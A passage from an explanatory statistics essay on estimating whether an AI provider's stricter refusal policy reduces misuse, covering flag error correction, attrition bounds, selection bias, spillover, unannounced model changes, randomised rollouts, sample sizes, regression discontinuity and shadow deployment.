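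Two numbers describe a flag's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real misuse that it catches, and specificity is the share of innocent accounts that it leaves alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. If p is the flagged rate, the true rate is

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

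With no false flags, specificity is 1 and the formula becomes p divided by sensitivity. If the flag catches 80 percent of misuse in both groups of the worked example, the policy group's true rate is 15/0.8 = 18.75 percent, and its rate under the old rule would have been 22/0.8 = 27.5 percent. The effect is then −8.75 points, larger than the −7 in the log. This estimate changes quickly if the flag catches less misuse in the policy group while still catching 80 percent in the comparison group.

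| Misuse caught in the policy group | True misuse rate in the policy group | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18.75% | −8.75 |
| 60% | 25% | −2.5 |
| 50% | 30% | +2.5 |

The estimated effect changes sign when the policy group's catch rate is about 54.5 percent. A rule from VanderWeele and Li (2018), *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, gives this figure without requiring either group's true misuse rate. The ratio of the flagged rates is 15/22, or about 0.68. For the policy to have had no effect, either the catch rate or the false-flag rate in the policy group must be at most 15/22 of its value in the comparison group, and 15/22 of the comparison group's 80 percent catch rate is about 54.5 percent. Unequal errors can create an apparent effect where there is none. VanderWeele and Li think analysts dismiss measurement error too easily, partly because equal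 errors in both groups usually make an effect look smaller.

False flags matter most when misuse is rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 conversations are misuse, and the classifier catches 78 percent of them but also flags 1 percent of harmless conversations, about the rates Anthropic reported for its self-assessment system. It would flag 78 real cases and 999 false ones. If a new policy halved misuse, total flags would fall from 1,077 to about 1,039, or less than 4 percent. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy mentions in police crash reports, warns that at a prevalence near one in a thousand, even the corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is nearly perfect.

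A flag can also miss most cases, which makes the logged rate too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automated judge that checked the work of AI agents handling transactions, and found that it caught about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. If a judge like that reported defects in 10 percent of turns, the true figure could be around 50 percent. A report of no defects would be almost no evidence that the agents were working properly.

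### Checking the flags by hand

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, the provider needs a validation sample, a set of accounts that people have labelled carefully. The sample has to include unflagged accounts, because reviewing only flagged ones would find false flags but no missed misuse. *Counting the Uncounted* sampled extra cases where its classifier was unsure, then weighted the results to correct for this. It estimated a sensitivity of 99.9 percent from 174 reports, but all of them had already passed an initial screening, so the figure doesn't cover cases the screening missed.

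Ideally, the reviewers wouldn't know which rule each account was under. A refusal could give this away, so it may be better to show them only the user's messages.

The provider also needs a separate validation sample for each group. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen without separate samples. Two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions with known answers, and a third model judged whether they were right. Measured against the known answers, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen.

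| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with one shared validation sample | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with a separate sample for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, with a separate sample for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and the shared correction amplified the difference. Using separate samples avoided a confident wrong answer, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ starts from the accuracy in the hand-labelled sample and uses the judge only to refine it. Its estimate had the right direction but overstated the lead.

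A provider comparing two policies could easily make the same mistake, since the policies produce different conversations for the classifier to read. Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) for each group and the difference between the groups. But a small difference in J isn't enough to justify sharing a sample. On mathematics questions, the same judge's J did not clearly differ between the two models, yet the shared correction still turned a true lead of 0.3 points into a deficit of 8.9.

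Estimating the error rates adds uncertainty. In the worked example, suppose the provider estimated sensitivity at 80 percent in each group, using 50 accounts per group that were known to have misused the system. The standard error of the corrected effect would be about 6.1 points, compared with 4.5 for the uncorrected estimate. Finding 50 such accounts under the new rule would also require reviewing far more than the 100 accounts in the policy group, so this method is better suited to larger logs. With only 300 accounts, the provider could have people read all of them instead.

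### One classifier for both groups

If the provider updated its classifier along with the policy, it can rerun one fixed version on all the conversations from both groups and both periods. This removes differences caused by the update but not those caused by users changing their wording, and an old classifier may be worse at recognising the new wording. Running both versions on all the conversations would at least show how much the estimate depends on which version is used. The earlier flags used for matching should also come from a single version.

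When hand labels are scarce, the provider can instead assume limits on the error rates and compute bounds on the effect. Suppose there are no false flags and the catch rate in each group is between 70 and 90 percent. The policy group's true misuse rate is then between 16.7 and 21.4 percent, and its rate under the old rule would have been between 24.4 and 31.4 percent. The effect is therefore between −14.8 and −3.0 points. If the catch rate could be as low as 60 percent, the bounds widen to −20.0 and +0.6 points, so the policy could have either reduced misuse or slightly increased it.

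The log can also misrecord which rule an account was under, for instance when its owner travels between regions. *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models* (2022) derives bounds for this kind of error, and the bounds widen as the assumed share of wrong records grows.

Kireyev had a similar problem with his refusal labels. For each of his seven clear results, he calculated what share of the conversations labelled as refusals would have to be mislabelled to reverse the sign. In the worst case, the share was between 24 and 51 percent, at least twice the rate at which a second judge disagreed with those labels. But when he changed the labels in two of the datasets and reran the full analysis, the sign reversed at lower rates of mislabelling than the formula predicted, in one case at 17.6 percent instead of 31.5. Simple thresholds like these may therefore overstate how much mislabelling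 a result can withstand.

### Accounts that leave

People who are refused more often may stop using the service. Kireyev measured whether people left a conversation but not whether they abandoned their accounts. However, he cites a 2020 study by Li and colleagues, in which a single failed exchange with a banking chatbot preceded about 45 percent of long-term departures.

Suppose the owners of 10 of the 100 accounts in the policy group stop using them after the change. These accounts produce no flags, so they count as clean in the log. That is correct for misuse on the provider's own service, and the estimate is still −7 points. But the owners may have moved to another company's chatbot, which matters if the provider wants to know whether the policy reduced misuse overall. The overall effect is −7 points if none of the ten misuse any chatbot, but if all ten do, 25 of the 100 owners are misusing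 a chatbot somewhere and the effect is 25 − 22 = +3 points.

The provider's log alone can't narrow that range, because it doesn't cover other services, but an assumption could. If all ten had earlier flags, the provider might assume that they misuse other systems at the 40 percent rate of previously flagged accounts under the old rule. Four of the ten would then misuse other systems, and the effect would be −3. People who are determined enough to move elsewhere could well have a higher rate. Some of the ten may also have opened new accounts on the same service, which a comparison of the original 100 accounts would miss.

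Leaving the ten accounts out of the analysis doesn't solve the problem, because the comparison group still includes people of the kind who left. The policy group's misuse rate becomes 15/90, or 16.7 percent, an apparent fall of 5.3 percentage points from the comparison group's 22 percent.

Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed a method for a similar problem using data from a randomised experiment on Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. Wages exist only for people with jobs, and the programme affected who had a job. Lee's method estimates the effect on the wages of people who would have a job with or without the programme. In the worked example, the equivalent group is the accounts that would stay under either rule.

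If no comparison accounts left, the calculation has three steps.

1. Find the excess. All the comparison accounts stayed, but only 90 percent of the policy group did, so 10 percent of the reweighted comparison group would have left under the new rule.
2. Remove that 10 percent in the two most extreme ways. Removing 10 clean accounts out of every 100 leaves a misuse rate of 22/90, or 24.4 percent. Removing 10 misusers leaves 12/90, or 13.3 percent.
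3. Subtract each rate from the policy group's 16.7 percent. The effect on accounts that would stay is between −7.8 and +3.3 points.

Account history can narrow these bounds. If all ten departures came from accounts that had never been flagged, only the never-flagged accounts in the comparison group need trimming. Those include 6 misusers per 60 accounts, so trimming can remove at most 6 misusers, and the bounds become −7.8 to −1.1. The provider could then say that the policy reduced misuse among accounts that stayed, barring sampling error and hidden confounding.

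The method assumes that the policy doesn't make some accounts leave while making others stay that would otherwise have left. In the example, every comparison account stayed, so the assumption is easy to accept. In a real log, some accounts leave under either rule, and a stricter policy might drive away some users while reassuring others, such as schools. The two groups could then have similar departure rates even if the policy greatly changed who stayed. *Better Lee Bounds* (Semenova, 2020) shows that the assumption fails for Job Corps as a whole. Semenova's version requires it to hold only among people with the same recorded characteristics, and uses those characteristics to tighten the bounds.

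Lee's bounds are often much narrower than the worst-case bounds. Ninety weeks after the experiment began, he estimated that Job Corps raised wages by 4.2 to 4.3 percent, although 54 percent of the wages were missing. The bounds were this narrow because he had to trim almost nobody. At week 208, the worst-case bounds ran from about −75 to +80 percent, while Lee could rule out effects below −3.7 and above 11.2 percent, even after allowing for sampling error.

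### Records that begin after a selection step

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, studied data in which the missing cases leave no record. American researchers often use records of police stops to test whether officers use force more often against Black and Hispanic people, but these records omit people whom officers saw and didn't stop. If officers stop white people only for serious crimes but stop others for minor reasons too, the stops of white people in the records are more dangerous on average. Officers may then appear to use force more often against white people, even if they are biased against everyone else.

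Adding more control variables often doesn't fix this. Even among stops with the same recorded time, place and circumstances, the records for one group may include minor cases that would not have led officers to stop someone in the other group. For New York City from 2003 to 2013, the usual method implied that officers handcuffed 10,000 Black and Hispanic people because of racial bias. Correcting for selection raised that estimate to about 56,000, and raised the estimated share of uses of force that were discriminatory from 10 to 39 percent. These corrections also depend on assumptions, including how many stops were discriminatory.

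Gaebler and colleagues argued that worries about this kind of bias "may be misplaced", and Knox, Lowe and Mummolo responded in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020). *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force* used differences in how readily officers in Chicago and Seattle made arrests to estimate who was at risk of arrest. Black people made up 56 percent of those arrested but about 49 percent of those at risk of arrest, and correcting for selection doubled the measured disparity. This seems to support the view that the bias can be large in practice, although the study used different cities and a different method.

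A misuse log has the same flaw if it includes only conversations that get past an early filter or reach a second message. Suppose 1,000 risky conversations reach a second message under the old rule, and 100 of them are serious misuse. Under the new rule, the model refuses more first requests. Most of the curious users leave, and only 400 conversations reach a second message, of which 80 are serious misuse. Serious cases have fallen by a fifth, but their share of recorded conversations has doubled from 10 to 20 percent. Matching the remaining conversations can't correct for this if the log doesn't distinguish curious users from determined ones.

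Providers can avoid this more easily than police researchers can. Knox and colleagues show that counts of all encounters, including those that didn't lead to a stop, would be enough to estimate the overall effect. A provider can log every request before any filter or refusal, and use the same starting point for both groups.

### Matching on what the policy has already changed

If an analyst matches accounts on their average session length after the change, to compare equally active users, they are matching on something the new rule may have affected. Suppose the two groups had 100 accounts each and were identical before the change, and the new rule stops seven people from misusing the system. Their sessions also become short because the model refuses them early.

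| Sessions after the change | Old rule: accounts | Old rule: misuse | New rule: accounts | New rule: misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 40 | 20 | 33 | 13 |
| Short | 60 | 2 | 67 | 2 |
| All | 100 | 22 | 100 | 15 |

The true effect is −7 points. Matching on session length weights the old-rule misuse rates by the new mix of 33 long and 67 short sessions, which gives an expected rate of 18.7 percent and an estimated effect of −3.7 points. The estimate is too small because the seven people who stopped misusing the system now have short sessions, so the analyst compares them with people who mostly never misused it.

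This kind of matching can also show an effect where there is none. Suppose instead that the new rule has no effect on misuse but makes 20 innocent users rephrase their questions, which lengthens their sessions. There are now 60 accounts with long sessions and 40 with short ones, and still 22 misusers. Matching on session length would predict a misuse rate of 31.3 percent under the old rule, so the new rule would appear to cut misuse by more than 9 points. In both cases, the matched groups would be perfectly balanced on session length.

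The same problem affects later prompts, the number of refusals an account has received, its moderation scores after the change and whether it upgraded to a paid plan. Kireyev avoids it by matching only on the first message of each conversation, which the user wrote before any refusal in that conversation. He also follows each conversation only as far as the user's next message, because conversations that began alike soon diverge.

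His approach can't be applied directly to a comparison of two policies, because users who expect refusals may reword even their first message. Someone who would have asked openly under the old rule might ask more cautiously under the new one, and text matching would then pair them with a user under the old rule who was cautious from the start.

The safest approach is to match only on what the log recorded before the change, such as an account's age on that date and its flags over the previous year. If the provider announced the policy in advance, the cutoff should be before the announcement. Accounts opened after the cutoff don't have this history, and the policy may have influenced who opened them. The provider can report the misuse rate of these accounts separately but shouldn't add them to the matched groups.

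### Retries and repeated users

In one of Kireyev's datasets, made up of risky conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, users retried or escalated the refused request in 78 percent of their non-empty follow-ups to a refusal. Across all his main datasets, users tried to pressure or trick the model in 20 percent of such follow-ups, compared with 6.5 percent of follow-ups to an answer.

Retries make a simple count of flagged conversations misleading. If a user asks for something harmful once and gets an answer, the log has one flagged conversation. If the model refuses and the user tries again in three new conversations, the log has four, even if the model refuses every time. Counting flagged accounts instead of conversations reduces this problem. The provider should also count harmful attempts and harmful answers separately, because a good policy might increase attempts while reducing harmful answers.

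In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues suggest a way to assess safeguards without relying only on flags. Testers estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, and a model then estimates how many people that effort would deter. This could help when the flags are unreliable, but it replaces errors in the log with assumptions about how misusers behave.

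Repeated users also make estimates from a log less precise. In the GPT-3.5-turbo dataset, 76 percent of the 29,936 conversations came from internet addresses that appeared more than once. Clustering, which groups the conversations by user, multiplied the standard error by 6.55. Without it, the effect of a refusal would have looked clearly positive, with a 95 percent interval of +6.0 to +10.3 points instead of −5.9 to +22.2. Because variance grows with the square of the standard error, the dataset gave only as much precision as about 700 independent conversations.

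The same can happen with accounts. Suppose the 300 accounts in the worked example belong to operators who run five each, and misuse has a correlation of 0.5 between accounts run by the same operator. A standard formula multiplies the variance by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3. The standard error rises from 4.5 to 7.8 points, and the interval around −7 becomes about −22 to +8.

### When one group affects the other

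Clustering doesn't correct the estimate when operators with accounts in both groups move their activity to the accounts still under the old rule. Suppose this raises the comparison group's misuse rate by 2 points in each row. Without the shift, the reweighted comparison rate would have been 20 percent instead of 22, so the policy lowered the policy group's rate by 5 points, not 7. The policy group has five fewer misusing accounts, but the 200 comparison accounts include four more, so the total has fallen by one rather than the seven estimated from the log.

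Shared techniques can have the same effect. People in the early regions may look for ways around the new rule and post what they find. If users elsewhere try those techniques, misuse also rises under the old rule, and the new policy looks better by comparison.

A provider can look for links between accounts, such as a shared payment method, and treat linked accounts as one unit. It can then repeat the analysis without operators who appear in both groups. A sudden rise in the comparison group's misuse just after the rollout could be a sign of spillover, although other events could also cause it. If the provider can argue that spillover raised the reweighted rate by at most 3 points, the effect on the policy group is between −7 and −4 points.

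### Changes that nobody announced

A comparison of two rules also assumes that each rule stays the same during the study. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, tested this assumption on commercial models. They used a system called AI Watchman to ask models every two weeks to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages about social issues. Because the pages stayed the same, changes in users couldn't explain changes in the refusal rate.

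Refusal rates changed over time in four of the five tracked systems. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent, while GPT-5's did not increase. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages on abortion rose from 0 to 20 percent. OpenAI had not announced either change.

Dai and colleagues could only speculate about the causes. The abortion figure reflects just two more refused pages. They tested whether chance could explain the changes by sending some pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular runs. It never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. They concluded that refusals of abortion content probably increased, but a single request per page is a noisy measure. About 70 percent of GPT-4.1's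 refusals also cited the length of the text, so a higher refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean a stricter safety policy.

A before-and-after comparison can't adjust for the date, because the date determines which rule applied. Kireyev could adjust for it because refused and answered conversations occurred in the same months, and doing so moved the estimates in his largest datasets by at most 0.13 points. Even in a rollout comparison, an unannounced change that affects only one model becomes part of the estimated effect if the policy group uses that model more.

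The provider should keep a dated record of every change to the model, its standing instructions and the classifier. It can also send a fixed set of prompts to both groups' systems every day, repeating each prompt several times. If the old system starts refusing more of these prompts halfway through the study, data from the later weeks no longer measure the effect of replacing the original rule, and the provider should analyse them separately.

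## What a randomised rollout would settle

Even a perfect log can't show whether the accounts that got the new rule early would have misused the system more or less than the others without it. A provider can avoid this problem by choosing at random which accounts get the rule first.

In the worked example, software would pick 100 of the 300 accounts at random. A fraud ring could still land mostly in one group by chance, but the standard error accounts for chance imbalances like this. The provider would no longer have to assume that there is no unmeasured confounding, because random assignment rules it out.

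If random assignment had produced the same table, the matching range would still be −23 to +11 points, because the same comparison accounts would be available for matching. But the provider wouldn't need to match. It could report the estimate of −7 points with its interval, and adjusting for the earlier flag would only correct a chance imbalance.

### Randomising the order

The provider can run a randomised comparison and still give every account the new rule eventually. In a staggered rollout, it splits the accounts at random into, say, four waves and switches on the rule for one wave each month. Until the last wave starts, it can compare misuse under the new and old rules in the same weeks. After that, no accounts remain under the old rule, so measuring long-term effects requires keeping a small group on it for longer.

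If the provider randomises individual accounts, an operator with accounts in both groups can shift work to the ones still under the old rule. Randomising whole operators, for example by linking accounts that share a payment method, puts all of an operator's known accounts under the same rule. Randomising whole regions also contains the spread of techniques among people who know each other, but not the spread of techniques posted on a public forum.

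Randomising larger groups makes the estimate less precise. With six regions, there are only 20 ways to choose three to get the new rule. Even if all three had less misuse than every other region, the one-sided p-value would be 1/20, or 0.05, however many accounts each region contained.

### How many accounts a trial needs

To compare two equal groups, the number of accounts needed in each is about

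n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²,

where p₀ and p₁ are the misuse rates under the old and new rules. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80 percent power, which is an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

| Misuse under the old rule | Misuse under the new rule | Accounts needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
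| 22% | 15% | 480 |
| 10 per 10,000 | 5 per 10,000 | 47,000 |
| 10 per 10,000 | 8 per 10,000 | 350,000 |
| 1 per 10,000 | 0.8 per 10,000 | 3.5 million |

The worked example is therefore too small even for a randomised trial. When misuse is rare, only a provider with a very large user base could detect a one-fifth drop in it.

These figures assume that the flag makes no errors and that accounts are independent. If the flag catches 78 percent of misuse and wrongly marks 1 percent of innocent accounts, the requirement rises from 350,000 accounts to about 7 million, because false flags far outnumber real cases. Randomising by region, with 10,000 accounts in each, would multiply the requirement by 11 if misuse had a correlation of only 0.001 between accounts in the same region.

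Random assignment also can't account for misuse that moves to other companies' chatbots, or for a flag that works less well under the new rule. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment in which some users of a social media platform saw randomly drawn posts. Treated users with a taste for toxic content were more likely to leave, and according to the study, such policies may push problematic users onto other platforms, where they cause harm.

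### Job training and the first test of matched estimates

A trial is worth this trouble only if non-randomised comparisons are inaccurate. Researchers can check this by taking a finished experiment, replacing its control group with a non-randomised comparison group, and seeing whether the result stays about the same.

In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde tested nonexperimental methods against a randomised experiment on an American job-training programme for people with very poor employment prospects. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) retells his study and reanalyses the data. In the experiment, training raised men's 1978 earnings by about $886. LaLonde then replaced the control group with men from two national surveys, who had earned about $14,000 and $19,000 in 1975, compared with $3,000 for the trainees. With these groups, the standard regression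 methods of the time often estimated that training had greatly reduced earnings.

In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reported much better results from propensity scores. They used a subset of the men whose 1974 earnings were on record, for whom the experimental effect was $1,794. Imbens and Xu applied ten methods to the same subset. With one of the surveys as the comparison group, the raw difference was −$8,497, but every adjusted estimate was positive and several were close to the experimental effect. When they dropped people who had no close counterpart in the other group, the estimates clustered around the recalculated experimental effect of $1,911.

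That success didn't carry over to the other data. With the second survey, the estimates ran from $4 to $2,420. After the same trimming they were closer together, but all were negative, while the experimental estimate was +$306. The samples were too small to rule out chance. In LaLonde's original, larger group of men, the modern methods again mostly gave similar estimates that missed the experimental result. Imbens and Xu think the one favourable dataset may have given researchers "a false sense of confidence".

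### Advertising experiments at Facebook

Job-training surveys record a handful of facts about each person. Facebook's logs are much closer to what an AI provider has, and Facebook's advertisers run large randomised experiments. Users in the control group never see the campaign's adverts, while those in the test group may see them, depending on how often they visit and whether the advert wins an automated auction.

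In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018) used data from 15 such experiments, with 2 million to 140 million users each. They ignored the control groups and compared test-group users who saw the adverts with similar ones who did not. They measured "lift", the extra purchases the adverts caused as a percentage of what the same users would have bought anyway.

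In one campaign, the true lift was 73 percent. The raw comparison gave 316 percent, and the best method with the richest data gave 74 percent. In another, the true lift was 2.4 percent and the closest estimate was 1,306 percent, more than 500 times the true figure. In a third, the true lift was also 2.4 percent, but nearly every adjusted estimate was negative. Matching had balanced the recorded characteristics well in all of these studies, so a balance check would not have distinguished the campaign with an accurate estimate from the other two.

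More data and better methods helped only a little. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the exercise with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 characteristics per user. They tried both matching within narrow bands of the propensity score and a doubly robust estimator built on neural networks.

| Outcome | Median lift in the experiments | Doubly robust | Matching on propensity score |
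|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Most experiments measured several outcomes, which gave 1,673 results to compare. The doubly robust estimate differed significantly from the experimental one in 75 percent of them, and the matched estimate in 89 percent. Both methods still did better than the raw comparison about four times out of five.

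The researchers attribute the errors more to the data than to the methods. Facebook's auction favours users who are likely to buy, using details that the company doesn't store for later analysis. A provider that switched on a safeguard for accounts flagged by a risk model would have much the same problem. One that started with certain regions for legal reasons would probably face milder selection, so errors this large may not be typical of policy rollouts.

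### A software feature with two outcomes

Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, studied a case closer to a rollout. In December 2022, Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random set of computers. Other users could already turn it on themselves, and in a separate sample they had done so on 4.5 percent of computers. Young and Dillon used the randomised computers to find the true effect and the separate sample to test whether adjustment could recover it.

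For a general measure of performance, all five methods gave intervals that contained the experimental result after the sample was trimmed and the models were carefully tuned. With badly tuned models, the doubly robust estimate was no better than the raw difference.

No method reproduced the experimental result for the outcome the feature was meant to change. The experiment showed a fall of 43 percent. The best adjusted estimate was a fall of 54 percent, barely different from the unadjusted one, because the recorded characteristics hardly predicted this outcome. A provider could face the same problem, since the usual account details may predict how much people use a chatbot far better than whether they misuse it.

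Sensitivity analysis made the biased estimate look more robust than the accurate one. To bring the biased estimate to zero, a hidden confounder would have had to explain about 75 percent of the remaining variation in both adoption and outcome, compared with 1.3 percent for the accurate estimate. This was because the biased estimate was very large and the accurate one very small. A high breakdown value is therefore good evidence about the sign of an effect, but poor evidence that its size is right.

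### Placebo outcomes

Without an experiment, a provider can still look for signs of hidden confounding by running a placebo test, which repeats the analysis on an outcome the policy could not have affected. If an "effect" appears there, something else must differ between the groups.

Imbens and Xu estimated the effect of training on earnings in 1975, before the training began. The true effect was therefore zero, and the experimental data gave roughly that. The estimates that used survey comparisons were all large and negative, even in the dataset where the main estimates had come out right. Someone with no experiment to check against would therefore have had good reason to distrust the main estimates.

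A failed placebo test doesn't prove that the main estimate is wrong. The placebo analysis cannot match on 1975 earnings, and matching on them might remove the bias. Imbens and Xu also describe a study of Massachusetts lottery players that passed its placebo tests convincingly, helped by six years of earnings data from before the win.

A provider could match accounts on their history up to two months before the change, then compare misuse in the month just before the change. If the policy group was already 5 points lower in that month, most of a −7 point estimate could be a difference that existed before the change. The provider could also compare failed card payments, which a refusal policy should hardly affect. A different kind of misuse is a worse choice because people may switch to it when the model refuses their first request.

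The placebo test needs as much data as the main analysis. With the 300 accounts in the example, a placebo estimate would have a margin of error of about 9 points, so finding no significant difference would mean very little. The test would also miss a fraud ring that appeared in the same week as the new policy, because it uses only data from earlier months.

### Whether it is acceptable to withhold a safeguard

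Kireyev gives several reasons for studying refusals from logs instead of running a trial. A trial of refusal policy means deliberately answering risky prompts that the policy would otherwise refuse. It also can't measure past behaviour, such as how users reacted to GPT-4's refusals in 2023. And companies that build products on another firm's model usually have no control over what it refuses. He accepts that a trial, when possible, is better for measuring effects on a whole population.

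Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, raise a similar worry about social media. Leaving some users unmoderated exposes others to harm, and malicious users might exploit the lack of moderation. With a chatbot, such users could open new accounts until one was assigned to the old rule.

The objection is strong when a trial would remove an existing safeguard, but weaker when the safeguard is new, because the accounts that wait are no worse off than before. If the provider was going to roll out the change in stages anyway, randomising the order need not make accounts wait longer on average.

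A provider can also estimate the harm from withholding the new rule from some accounts during the trial. If the rule cuts misuse from 10 to 8 per 10,000 accounts, keeping 350,000 accounts on the old rule would lead to about 70 extra misusing accounts. The provider could shrink that group to about 213,000 and still have 80 percent power by putting nine times as many accounts under the new rule. Learning whether a rule works may justify 70 extra accounts sending insults, but it would not justify 70 extra accounts seeking help with a biological weapon, so rules against that sort of misuse should go to everyone at once.

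### Trials that platforms have run

Social media companies have run randomised trials of moderation, apparently without serious harm. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials on Nextdoor, a network for neighbours, each with 100,000 users. In the first, the company introduced a comment filter in five waves in 2022 and randomly assigned half the members in each wave to see comments unfiltered. The filter reduced views of offensive comments by only 12 percent, because it acted only after someone reported them. In the second, a filter scored posts as soon as people wrote them and cut views of offensive posts by 95 percent.

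Neither trial found a significant change in how often people visited, how much they posted, or how much offensive content they wrote. However, a fall of a quarter in offensive comments could easily have gone undetected in the first trial, even with 100,000 people. Control members wrote an average of 0.012 offensive comments in 30 days, and the published standard deviations imply a margin of error of about 0.004.

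The trials also randomised readers rather than authors. Someone who wrote an offensive post lost about half their audience whichever group they were in, so comparing the groups couldn't show whether losing an audience discourages authors. Randomising whole neighbourhoods would have come closer to showing this.

The experiments closest to a randomised rollout of an AI safeguard use recruited participants. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) warned a random subset of people before they talked to a model instructed to change their minds, and found that the warning reduced the model's influence by roughly 46 percent. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared ways of refusing a request, and found that people disliked all refusals but minded less when the chatbot explained the refusal. Neither study measured misuse, and no AI company appears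 to have published a randomised trial of a refusal policy that did.

### Thresholds in a classifier's score

Some safeguards already create something close to an experiment. If a system blocks every request that scores above 0.70, requests scoring 0.69 and 0.71 are nearly the same, but the system blocks only the second. A regression discontinuity design compares what users do after requests just below and just above the threshold. Blocked and unblocked requests never share a score, so the analyst can't match on it and has to assume that, without the block, misuse would change smoothly across the threshold.

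In practice the line is often blurred, because human reviewers or other rules also block some requests. The estimate is then

effect = (jump in later misuse at the threshold) / (jump in the chance of being blocked).

If the chance of being blocked rises from 20 to 70 percent at the threshold and later misuse drops from 12 to 10 percent, a block reduces later misuse by 2/0.5, or 4 percentage points.

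Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used this design on 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. Facebook's classifier for violence and incitement hid comments that scored above one threshold and deleted those above a higher one. Among users without recent violations, those just below the deletion threshold had an average of 0.23 further comments hidden or deleted in the next week. Deletion lowered that by 0.12, or about half. This reduction lasted at least four weeks. Deletion also reduced how much people commented, but that effect faded. Hiding comments had no clear effect, which fits the Nextdoor results.

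In short threads, deletion also reduced rule-breaking by other people. That is direct evidence of spillover between users and a good reason to randomise groups.

However, the design estimates the effect only for borderline cases, and a person whose request scores 0.99 may react quite differently from one whose request scores 0.71. The Facebook study also used the platform's own moderation system to count rule-breaking, so users who had merely learned to avoid detection would look reformed.

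### Running the rule without enforcing it

A provider can also test a new rule in shadow deployment. The software scores live requests and records which ones the new rule would have refused, while the model keeps answering under the old rule. This shows how many legitimate users the new rule would refuse and gives the baseline misuse rate needed to plan a trial.

Suppose the shadow log shows that the new rule would have stopped 25 of the 38 misusing accounts in the comparison group. If everyone behaved as before, the group's misuse rate would fall from 19 to 6.5 percent. But users in a shadow deployment never see a refusal, so they can't respond to one by rewording the request, giving up or leaving. The true fall could be much smaller if people find ways around the rule, or larger if a refusal discourages them from trying again.

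A randomised rollout protects some accounts from the start, whereas shadow deployment leaves every account under the old rule while it runs, even though it may look more ethical because it treats everyone alike. With a short shadow period followed by a staggered rollout, the provider could compare the predicted fall in misuse with the actual fall, and the difference would show how much users had adapted.
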